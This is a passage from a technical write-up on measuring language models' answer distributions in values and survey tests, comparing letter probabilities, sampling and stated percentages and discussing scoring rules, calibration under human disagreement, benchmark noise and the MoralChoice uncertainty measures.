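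The mismatch rate and the distance can disagree. A shift from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.6) leaves the top option unchanged, so it counts only toward the distance. A shift from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) barely affects the distance but counts as a full mismatch. Most of the text-completion models had higher mismatch rates and lower distances than their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that the text-completion models often gave the top options nearly equal probabilities.

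The results of all three methods changed noticeably when the prompt changed. Inverse perplexity was the most stable overall, with the lowest distances on every model and lower mismatch rates on Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Neither sampling nor letter probabilities was consistently more stable than the other, although sampling was more stable on the Llama and Qwen models when the options changed. Larger models were more stable with every method.

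Models that were sensitive to the prompt were generally also sensitive to the order and symbols of the options. The correlations across models were:

| Method | Mismatch rate | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.93 | 0.89 |

All of these are statistically significant except the 0.53. The largest single effect came from whether the option letter was read with or without a leading space. Some models, such as Bloomz, put more probability on "A" with the space, and reading the wrong version could change the top option on more than half of the questions. The main experiments therefore included both versions.

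The ranking of the methods should be treated with caution. Inverse perplexity flattens distributions, as the "Strongly agree" example showed, and two flattened distributions are closer together than the originals, so some of its low distances may come from the formula. Sampling, by contrast, can look less stable than it is. If a model chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, two sets of ten replies to the same prompt will have different majority answers about 39% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Some of the measured instability of sampling is therefore probably noise, and a hundred replies per prompt would have made the comparison fairer.

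Stability alone proves little, because a method that always returned equal probabilities would be perfectly stable but useless. The team therefore also added a country to the prompt (the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic, China, Mexico or Egypt) and checked whether the model's distribution moved closer to that country's survey results. It did for every method and model except sampling on Llama-3.2-3B. Letter probabilities improved the most on most models. Sampled answers changed less on some models, including Falcon, Mistral and Llama-3.1-70B.

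That difference is a little puzzling. If a model begins its reply with an option letter, sampling at a temperature of 1 estimates the letter probabilities with some noise, so the two methods should agree on average. When they don't, it is probably because the model often begins with something else, or because many replies contain no valid option and pull the distribution toward equal shares.

Finally, the team compared the distributions with the models' ratings of actions. GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday scenarios for each survey question, with two actions that reflect opposite answers. In one scenario about the importance of family, a spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the home, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care facility. Each model rated both actions, and the researchers correlated the ratings with the probability on the corresponding end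 of the survey scale. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. The correlation for sampled answers reached about 0.4 on Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, while some smaller models had no significant correlation or a negative one. The link is weak even though the ratings are also answers to questions, not actions.

### Which method comes closest to people

Several studies have compared these methods by how well they reproduce survey results. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to imitate groups such as Democrats or women. They compared letter probabilities, stated percentages and a variant of sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in a row in a single reply. Their measure was total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. For GPT-4 the average distances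 were:

| Method | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 |
| Letter probabilities, adjusted by temperature | 0.273 |
| 30 answers in a row | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Equal probability on every option | 0.363 |

GPT-4's raw letter probabilities did worse than a baseline that ignored the question. Adjusting the temperature halved the distance, so much of the problem was that the model put too much probability on its top option. In the team's test with a simulated coin, the probability of the token "H" was also far from the chance of heads given in the prompt, while the stated percentages and the 30-toss sequences were much closer to it.

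Later results are mostly consistent with this. Ahnert and colleagues simulated 32 million survey answers with eight methods and ten open-weight models. They gave each model a description of a real respondent and asked how that person would answer. The percentages that the models stated matched the answer distributions of subgroups well on all four surveys. Compared with first-token probabilities, stated percentages reduced the total variation distance from the real answers by about 0.22 and 0.30 on two German election surveys, but only by a statistically insignificant 0.03 on an American one.

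Among larger models (32 to 70 billion parameters), first-token answers were also the least consistent when the options changed. Their agreement across four versions of the options was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.60 for stated percentages and 0.74 when the software forced the model to write one of the valid options. However, forcing also prevents a model from refusing when it otherwise would have.

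*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models predict a population's answers more accurately when asked to state the distribution than when researchers sample the models' answers. The exceptions are models trained specifically on human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution.

The probabilities a model states can differ greatly from how often it picks each option. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model either picked a travel destination repeatedly or stated probabilities for many destinations. Its picks fell almost entirely on the same few places, while a single stated distribution covered 34 or 35. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 hardly narrowed the difference.

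Stated percentages therefore have the best record at matching people's answers, but they are the best method only if the aim is to predict those answers. A researcher who wants to know what answers users will get from a model needs letter probabilities or samples, even if these are much further from public opinion. Ahnert and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to tests of the models' own alignment.

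Liu and colleagues propose a compromise, a weighted average of the letter probabilities and the stated percentages. Across six models and three datasets, the top option under this method matched the most probable letter 95.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone, but the distance from the human distribution rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. The method is useful for simulating a survey, but its result is harder to interpret as a measurement of the model, because it is neither how often the model gives each answer nor the percentages it outputs when asked.

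### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. If *c* stands for one possible chain, the probability of answer *a* to question *Q* is:

*P*(*a* | *Q*) = Σ *P*(*c* | *Q*) × *P*(*a* | *Q*, *c*), summed over all possible chains

The letter probabilities at the end of one chain give only *P*(*a* | *Q*, *c*), which is usually close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already reached an answer. Suppose that, on the question about the colleague, half of a model's chains conclude that it's best to send the manager to him (A) and half that honesty comes first (B). After any one chain, the chosen letter may have a probability of 0.99, which makes the model look certain even though its answers are split evenly across chains.

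*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by asking seven models general-knowledge questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, every model gave its chosen letter a higher probability on average, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Better accuracy doesn't fully explain the increase. On questions where Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer both ways, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.06 to 0.21. None of the seven was a dedicated reasoning model, but the mechanism should be the same in those models, because their answer letter also depends on the text before it.

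To estimate the full distribution, the researcher has to sample many complete chains of reasoning and count the final answers. Averaging the letter probabilities at the end of each chain is also valid, but it saves few samples because these probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1. A test with 206 questions, each in nine forms, would need 185,400 chains at 100 per form.

Researchers can also track the distribution while the model reasons. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, stopped chains of reasoning at several points and sampled new continuations from each. On one maths problem, 12 was the more likely answer at first, but 18 later became more likely. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) uses a method that takes less compute, scoring the text of each option after every sentence of reasoning. These scores measure what the model would answer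 if it had to stop there, which may differ from the answer it would reach if it kept reasoning.

Turning the reasoning off, as Wang and Li did, makes the letter probabilities informative again. But the results then describe the model without reasoning and may not hold when users leave it on.

### Which models give access to token probabilities

Access to token probabilities depends on the provider and often on the model. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues could still obtain them from two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *MORABLES* reported in 2025 that the probabilities were unavailable for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) used the probabilities of the top 20 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but had to add repeated sampling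 for GPT-5. Providers can change what they offer, so a researcher should check the documentation for the exact model version.

A study that covers both models that provide token probabilities and models that don't may mix methods. Samway and colleagues used token probabilities where they could and ten samples at a temperature of 1 elsewhere. With ten samples, an option with a true probability of 5% gets an estimate of exactly 0 about 60% of the time, whereas token probabilities would show the 5%. A model measured by sampling could therefore appear more one-sided than a model with the same distribution measured by token probabilities. Sampling from both models would make the comparison fair, and the researcher could check how far the sampled estimates are from the token probabilities for the model that provides them.

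## How labels are turned into scores

To compare models, researchers use a formula to score each answer against its reference, then average the scores over the items. The choice of formula can decide which model ranks higher.

### Scores that use an answer key

Accuracy is 1 for an item if the model's top option matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Other scores use the soft label. The simplest is the average probability of the keyed option, which *FarsiMCQGen* calls "soft accuracy". It equals the model's expected accuracy when it answers each item once by sampling at a temperature of 1.

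The log score is the logarithm of the same probability:

log score = log₂ *q*(key)

The log score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the keyed option. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and drops by 1 each time the probability halves. It has no lower limit, so a single item with a tiny probability on the keyed option can dominate an average over hundreds of items.

The Brier score also depends on the other options. If *q*ᵢ is the model's probability for option *i* and *r*ᵢ is the reference's:

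Brier score = Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

With an answer key, *r*ᵢ is 1 for the keyed option and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 2, which a model gets if it assigns probability 1 to a wrong option. Scores from different papers may not be comparable because conventions differ. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) defines the score for a yes-or-no event as one squared difference, which is half of the sum above. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

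### Scores that use a human response distribution

The Brier formula works unchanged if *r*ᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i*. A common alternative is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σᵢ *r*ᵢ log₂(*r*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Suppose each respondent's answer served in turn as the key. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is how far the model's average log score would fall below that of a model whose probabilities matched the human shares exactly. Swapping the model and the people in the formula gives a different number. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, because it compares both distributions with their midpoint, *m*ᵢ = (*q*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ)/2:

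JS = ½ Σᵢ *r*ᵢ log₂(*r*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Many papers instead report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance.

In the running example, the human shares are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Model X gives (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) and Model Y gives (0.95, 0.04, 0.01). The last column shows the hard label, which is (1, 0, 0) for both models.

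| Score | Reference | Model X | Model Y | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Key: A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability on the keyed option | Key: A | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Log score (higher is better) | Key: A | −1.06 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | Key: A | 0.494 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | People | 0.008 | 0.340 | 0.420 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence (lower is better) | People | 0.036 | 1.198 | infinite |
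| Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | People | 0.008 | 0.205 | 0.311 |

The two Brier rows use the same formula and the same probabilities, so the ranking reverses only because the reference differs. When scored against people's answers, Model Y is not much better than a hard label.

### Proper scoring rules

Weather forecasters faced a related problem. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier (1950) was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

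The average probability on the keyed option is not proper. Suppose you believe that A will turn out right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and you report *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B:

expected score = 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*

This rises with *x*, so you do best by reporting 100/0, which earns 0.6 on average, while the honest 60/40 earns 0.52.

Under the Brier score, the same report has an expected penalty of:

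0.6 × 2(1 − *x*)² + 0.4 × 2*x*² = 2(*x* − 0.6)² + 0.48

The squared term is zero only at *x* = 0.6, so reporting your beliefs gives the lowest expected Brier score, 0.48. Reporting 100/0 gives 0.80. The same holds for any number of options. If your beliefs are *p*ᵢ and you report *q*ᵢ, the expected Brier score is Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)² + 1 − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ². Your report affects only the first sum, which is 0 when you report your beliefs.

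Gneiting and Raftery call the first of these rules the "linear score" and warn that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". The log score is strictly proper. With three or more options, the log score and its rescaled versions are the only proper rules that depend solely on the probability given to the outcome, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. With the beliefs above, any report that puts more than half on A has an expected accuracy of 0.6. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) attributes this to the threshold, because two forecasts on the same side of it always get the same accuracy.

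Developers can adjust a language model's probabilities to improve its benchmark score. For example, lowering the temperature toward 0 raises Model X's probability on the keyed option from 0.48 toward 1 without changing its top answer. A benchmark that used this probability as its score would reward developers for removing all uncertainty from the model's answers.

The Brier score is strictly proper in both rows of the table but ranks the models in opposite orders, so propriety does not settle which reference to use. The score rewards honest probabilities about whatever the reference records. A key records the option most people chose, and a model that can identify that option should put nearly all its probability on A. If the outcomes are individual respondents, the model is predicting the answer of a randomly chosen person, and the best report is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Using the formula above,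 the average Brier score over individual respondents is 0.588 for Model X and 0.920 for Model Y. Both averages include 0.58 that comes from disagreement among the respondents, which no model can avoid.

### Zeros

The infinite value in the table comes from the term for option B, 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0), because 40% of people chose B and the hard label gives it a probability of 0. Every hard label has an infinite divergence on any item where people were not unanimous, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence cannot rank hard labels on those items.

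Replacing each 0 with a small number gives a finite result, but the result then depends mostly on that number. The divergence of the hard label is 1.98 bits if B and C each get 0.01, and 8.60 bits if they each get 0.000001.

Soft labels estimated from repeated answers have the same weakness, because a small sample can miss a rare option such as Model X's C. A standard remedy is to add a small count to every option before dividing. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested this on annotators' votes and got the best results by adding 1/*k* to each of the *k* options. For ten answers from Model X that split five, five and none, this gives (0.485, 0.485, 0.030) and a divergence of 0.08 bits, which is usable, though more than twice the true value of 0.036.

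Probabilities close to 0 can also change a ranking. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained classifiers to predict which of 28 emotions annotators would see in Reddit comments. Their method had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators' votes (0.490, compared with 0.528 to 0.538 for three alternatives) but the highest Kullback-Leibler divergence (2.33, compared with 1.51 to 1.54). Lower is better for both measures, so the method ranks best on the first and worst on the second, although the paper treats the two as agreeing. The rankings probably differ because, on comments where annotators disagreed strongly, the method gave almost no probability to emotions that only a minority had chosen, as the paper's appendix shows.

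The choice of measure for a values test depends on how serious an error it is for a model to treat a minority's answer as nearly impossible. The Kullback-Leibler divergence penalizes this error more than any other, while the Brier score and the Jensen-Shannon divergence penalize it only slightly if the minority is small.

### Ordered options

None of the scores so far depends on which options resemble each other. That is reasonable for the colleague example, where the options have no natural order, but many survey questions offer a scale. Take an invented item with these results:

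| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Model U | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model V | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Both models assign 0.30 too little probability to "strongly agree". Model U assigns that 0.30 to "agree", while Model V assigns it to "strongly disagree". Model V's mistake seems much worse, but both models get a Brier score of 0.18.

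The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, separates them. It is the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to travel. On a scale with *k* equally spaced options it is easy to compute from running totals:

W = Σⱼ |*F*(*j*) − *G*(*j*)| / (*k* − 1), summed over *j* = 1 to *k* − 1

*F*(*j*) is the model's total probability on options 1 to *j*, and *G*(*j*) is the share of people who chose one of them. Dividing by *k* − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1 on scales of any length. Model U's running totals are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, and people's are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, so its distance is 0.3/3 = 0.10. Model V's running totals are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, so its distance is 0.9/3 = 0.30.

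Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, gave models the age, sex, education and country of a type of respondent and compared the models' answers with the World Values Survey. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B had an average normalised distance of 0.436 from Chinese respondents, which means its probability would have had to move, on average, 44% of the length of the scale to match theirs. This was the worst result for any of the three models in any of the three countries.

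The formula above requires an extra assumption about the spacing between options. It treats the step from "strongly agree" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "disagree", although only the second goes from agreement to disagreement. *ChronoCulture* (2026) uses a more general version that multiplies each gap by the distance to the next option and divides by the length of the whole scale. Researchers can choose other spacings in this version, but it gives no guidance on what they should be. "Don't know" has no position on the scale, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns positions only to substantive answers. Researchers who leave out "don't know" should report how often the model and the people chose it, because a model that mostly answers "don't know" could still match the survey perfectly on its few other answers.

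For surveys that mix ordered and unordered questions, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses the Wasserstein distance for the ordered ones and total variation distance for the rest. Total variation is the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which every pair of different options is treated as 1 apart. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered questions, but uses the Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered ones. When scores from both kinds of question are averaged together, an error of one step on a four-point scale counts a third as much as any error on an unordered question, so a model can look better on a topic because more of the topic's questions are ordered. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) avoids this by reporting total variation and Wasserstein distance as separate averages.

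Some studies compare only the average position on the scale, which can hide complete disagreement. If half the people strongly agree and half strongly disagree, a model that splits its probability evenly between "agree" and "disagree" matches their average but gives no probability to either option they chose. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.33.

The Wasserstein distance also rewards exaggeration when the reference is a single answer, because it reduces to the model's average distance from that answer. A forecaster minimises this distance by putting all the probability on one option, the median of their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery prove the equivalent for a squared version. They recommend scores based on squared differences between the running totals, which are proper. On the invented item, the sum of those squares is 0.09 for Model U and 0.27 for Model V, so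 this score also reflects how far apart the options are.

### Calibration against the majority

Researchers often also ask whether a model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.9. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the items into bins by the probability of the model's top option, takes the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

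ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − average top probability_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of items in bin *b*, and *n* is the total.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a sensible check for questions of fact, but it is misleading when "right" means "matches the majority". If people split 50/40/10 on each of 100 items and a model reproduces those shares exactly, its top option is always the majority's choice, so its accuracy is 1. But its top probability is always 0.5, so its ECE is 0.5, which is very bad. A model that gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.99 every time has an ECE of 0.01.

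Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed this with real data from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An artificial classifier that returned the exact share of people who chose each label had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a trained classifier, had an ECE of 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the classifier that matched the annotators exactly. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its ECE to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

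Kohli ran a fuller comparison on the same kind of data in 2026, training one classifier on majority labels and another on the distribution of all 100 judgements. The results on 467 test items, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Measure | Trained on majority labels | Trained on full distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.036 | 0.098 |
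| Brier score against human shares | 0.118 | 0.079 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence from human shares | 0.226 | 0.136 |

The two classifiers' accuracies do not differ significantly. The classifier trained on majority labels is much better calibrated by ECE, but the other classifier does much better on both comparisons with the full human distribution. Kohli's explanation is the one given above. For example, if annotators split 62/25/13 and the classifier gives its top option 0.62, ECE counts the 0.38 shortfall from 1 as underconfidence.

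The second classifier was trained to minimise the same divergence that the last row reports, which may have given it an unfair advantage on that measure but not on the Brier score. Kohli also repeated the training with 80 annotators and tested against the other 20, and training on distributions still did better.

Inoshita and Ueno found that adjusting the temperature of their emotion classifier improved its ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but worsened its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators' votes from 0.490 to 0.528. Fit to the majority label and fit to the full set of votes can therefore move in opposite directions. Their explanation is that majority-based calibration penalizes a classifier for spread that reflects real disagreement. This doesn't match the adjustment, which divided the logits by about 2 and so increased the spread. The classifier had been overconfident by the standard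 of the majority, and making it less confident took it further from the annotators' votes. With only three to five annotators per comment and 28 emotions, the extra spread probably went largely to emotions that nobody had chosen.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) rejected ECE for this reason in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, which studies disagreement over handwritten digits. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution instead, with the Brier score as a check. Kohli keeps the idea of calibration but changes the reference. He groups the items by the probability the classifier gives to an option and compares that probability with the average share of annotators who chose the option. By this measure, the error is 0.031 for the classifier trained on distributions and 0.090 for the one trained on majority labels,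 which reverses their ranking by ordinary ECE.

As a replacement, Baan and colleagues propose the total variation distance on each item. This is a proper scoring rule only if the reference is the population's actual distribution, though they describe it as proper. Against a single respondent, the distance is 1 minus the probability on that person's answer, which is the linear score again. With three respondents per item and a true split of 60/40, a reported split of 67/33 has the lowest expected distance. The best expected Brier score comes from reporting 60/40, however many respondents there are, so the Brier score is the safer choice for datasets with few judgements per item.

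### A benchmark with both kinds of score

MMDM, the decision benchmark introduced earlier, reports accuracy and a soft Brier score side by side for 28 models. They are "decision models", which return a probability for every option in one step and write no reasoning. Some of the results are:

| Model | Single-answer accuracy | Soft Brier error |
|---|---|---|
| WeMM-JEV 27B | 76.00% | 0.2327 |
| KnowLine 31B Gen1 | 75.07% | 0.1233 |
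| Jev 1.14.0 | 67.17% | 0.1101 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 56.57% | 0.3333 |
| Uniform guessing | 25.35% | 0.2051 |

WeMM-JEV has the highest accuracy, but its probabilities are worse than giving every option the same probability. Jev has the lowest soft Brier error, but its accuracy is almost nine points below WeMM-JEV's. KnowLine does well on both measures, so a model doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. Sixteen of the 28 models have a higher soft Brier error than uniform guessing, one of them by only 0.0001.

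In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, one of nine records lacks a review stamp, and somebody draws three at random. The result scores 3 if the faulty record is drawn and 4 otherwise, so the correct probabilities are 0.333 for a score of 3 and 0.667 for a score of 4. Jev gave 0.590 and 0.310, nearly the reverse, even though it has the best soft Brier error overall. Microsoft Decision-1, one of the weaker models on this measure, came closer with 0.191 and 0.754.

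A hard label on the right option often scores better than an even spread, though one on a wrong option can score worse. In the example, equal probabilities on all five levels of the scale, from 0 to 4, would have a Brier score of 0.356, where lower is better. Putting all the probability on 4 would score 0.222, and putting it all on 3 would score 0.889.

The accuracy column covers items with one right answer, while the soft Brier error column covers items with an uncertain outcome, most of which ask for a score on a rubric. WeMM-JEV may therefore be worse at the second kind of task. The results do not show, as the running example does, that the same predictions can score well on accuracy and badly on Brier score. The soft references were also calculated, as with the nine records, rather than taken from people's answers. Even so, the results suggest that in a values test, high accuracy on items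 with an agreed answer is little evidence of how good the model's probabilities will be on items without one.

### Noise in a benchmark average

Recording probabilities also makes the average more precise, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

Let *p* be the probability that a model gives the keyed option on an item. One sampled answer scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the *n* items are independent draws from a larger pool of possible items, the average score has the variance:

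[Var(*p*) + mean of *p*(1 − *p*)] / *n*

The first term arises because *p* varies across items, and the second because the model's answers are sampled at random. If the researcher records *p* instead of a sampled answer, the expected average stays the same but the second term disappears, leaving Var(*p*)/*n*. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never negative, this cannot increase the variance.

In Miller's example, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(*p*) is 1/12 and the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/6. Using probabilities therefore cuts the variance from 1/(4*n*) to 1/(12*n*), a reduction of two thirds. On a test with 206 questions, the standard error would fall from 3.5 percentage points to 2.0. Sampling each question several times also reduces the variance, but by less. Two answers per question remove a third of it and four remove half. No number of samples can remove more than two thirds, because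 the differences between questions remain.

Recording probabilities instead of single samples reduces noise more when the model is undecided. The variance of a single sampled answer, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.25 for Model X on the colleague question, which is the maximum to two decimal places, and 0.05 for Model Y. On a test where a model is nearly certain of every answer, the two methods give almost the same precision. The reduction matters more if the researcher cares only about this set of questions, such as a fixed survey, because variation between items is then not a source of error and recording the probabilities removes all of the noise.

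Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove the sampling noise. In the example, greedy decoding turns every *p* above 0.5 into 1 and every other *p* into 0, so the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance with a single sampled answer, so greedy decoding does not reduce it. Greedy decoding can also shift the average. If *p* is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 0.67 with sampling and 0.75 with greedy decoding.

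The argument fails if *p* is not the probability that the model would give the keyed answer, which can happen when the model reasons or writes other words before answering. Miller recommends repeated sampling in such cases. The formula also assumes independent items. Treating six question forms of the same scenario as independent makes the error bars too narrow, whether the researcher records hard or soft labels. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

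Finally, the argument covers only scores that are an average of *p*. For distances from a human response distribution, sampling does more than add noise around the right value. If a researcher estimates the option distribution from *N* answers, the expected Brier score is too high by:

Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) / *N*

With ten samples, Model X's expected Brier score against people's answers is 0.062 instead of 0.008, and Model Y's is 0.350 instead of 0.340. Averaging over more items doesn't remove this error, because it has the same sign on every item. The error is largest for models that spread their probability across the options. Researchers can estimate it by replacing each *q*ᵢ with its observed share and *N* with *N* − 1, and then subtract it from the score.

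A small number of respondents inflates the score in the same way. If a two-option dilemma divides the population evenly, a model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 would still have an average Brier score of 0.016 against the judgements of 32 people. Russo and colleagues' collection has about that many per dilemma.

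## What kinds of uncertainty each label records

A Brier score depends only on the numbers in the option distribution, and models that behave quite differently can produce the same numbers. Take a two-option version of the question about the colleague, in which you can either (A) suggest that the manager ask him or (B) tell her he has been leaving early. A probability of 0.5 on each option could mean any of five things:

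- The model is torn on the item. It picks A about half the time under every wording, and a good reason for either option shifts the balance.
- The model's choice depends on the question form. It always picks A under one wording and always B under another, so the 0.5 is only an average.
- The model reports doubt about what is right. It writes that A has a 50% chance of being the right thing to do.
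- The model predicts that people divide. It writes that 50% of people would choose A.
- The model is answering at random, and would split its answers on any item at all.

"Torn" describes a pattern in the answers and does not imply an inner struggle. A single hard label does not show this pattern. A soft label shows the probability of 0.5 but not what it means, so the researcher needs further tests.

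### Telling the five meanings apart

Repeated questions, changed question forms and a few control items can separate a torn model from one that depends on the wording or answers at random:

| | Repeat the same form | Change the form | Ask an item with an agreed answer | Add a relevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn on the item | Answers split | Answers still split | One-sided | Balance shifts |
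| Depends on the question form | Same answer each time | Answer changes | Often one-sided | Hard to predict |
| Answering at random | Answers split | Answers still split | Answers still split | No change |

The item about the driver and the pedestrian is a good control, because a model that splits its answers between waiting and accelerating is probably not following the task. But a model could handle such easy items and still pick arbitrarily on hard ones, so the last column gives a test for the hard items. If the prompt adds that the colleague asked you to keep his absences private, a model whose split answers reflect competing considerations should shift toward A, while one that picks arbitrarily should not change.

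Researchers have to ask a model separately how sure it is that its answer is right. A model could pick A every time and still put the chance that A is right at 50%, much as a person may have to act before making up her mind. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four small models rate their certainty from 0 to 1 after each answer to a value question. The answers often varied between runs, and more variation did not always go with lower reported confidence. A researcher therefore can't infer a model's doubt from the spread of its choices, or the spread from its doubt.

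A researcher can test whether a model is predicting other people's answers by naming different populations in the question. On the survey item about democracy and the economy, respondents in Russia chose the economy about twice as often as those in the United States, so a good forecast should show a similar gap when the question names each country in turn. The model's own choice has no obvious reason to change with the country named. If it does change, the model may be forecasting even though the question asked for a choice.

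When Shaw and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose an action in a moral scenario, they found written reasoning about what somebody in that situation was likely to do.

### The MoralChoice measures

A model can split its probability between the answers to a question and also change its answer when the question is reworded. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues published the first full set of measures for separating these two kinds of uncertainty, along with the MoralChoice scenarios.

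They start from the action likelihood, the total probability of all the replies that amount to choosing the same option:

action likelihood of option *i* = Σ *P*(*s* | *x*), summed over all replies *s* that choose option *i*

Here *x* is the item in one particular form. "A", "I'd go with A" and the full text of option A all count toward the same option. The team estimates the action likelihood by sampling replies and counting how many choose each option. The action entropy is the entropy of the resulting distribution over options. With two options, it is 1 bit at an even split and 0.72 bits at an 80/20 split.

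Both of these describe one question form. For *n* forms of the same item, let *q*ᵢ(*z*) be the probability of option *i* under form *z*. The marginal action likelihood is the average over the forms:

*m*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ_z *q*ᵢ(*z*)

The marginal action entropy is the entropy of this average, −Σᵢ *m*ᵢ log₂ *m*ᵢ. Scherrer and colleagues' general definition allows a different weight for each form, ideally one that reflects how often users word a question that way. Because these frequencies are unknown, they weight all forms equally and warn that other weights could lead to different conclusions.

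Two more measures look inside the average. The average entropy within a form is:

QF-E = (1/*n*) Σ_z *H*(*z*), where *H*(*z*) = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(*z*) log₂ *q*ᵢ(*z*)

Question-form consistency is 1 minus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of each form's distribution from the overall average:

QF-C = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ_z Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(*z*) log₂(*q*ᵢ(*z*) / *m*ᵢ)

With only two forms, the part after "1 −" is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them.

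These definitions imply a simple identity. Splitting the logarithm of the fraction gives:

1 − QF-C = (1/*n*) Σ_z Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(*z*) log₂ *q*ᵢ(*z*) − (1/*n*) Σ_z Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(*z*) log₂ *m*ᵢ

Everything before the minus sign equals −QF-E. After the minus sign, log₂ *m*ᵢ is the same for every form, so averaging *q*ᵢ(*z*) over the forms leaves Σᵢ *m*ᵢ log₂ *m*ᵢ, which is the marginal entropy with its sign reversed. Therefore:

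marginal entropy = QF-E + (1 − QF-C)

The total uncertainty is the uncertainty within a form plus the disagreement between forms. (If the forms have unequal weights, the identity still holds as long as all three quantities use the same ones.)

Here are three invented models, each with two wordings of the same two-option item. The entropies are in bits.

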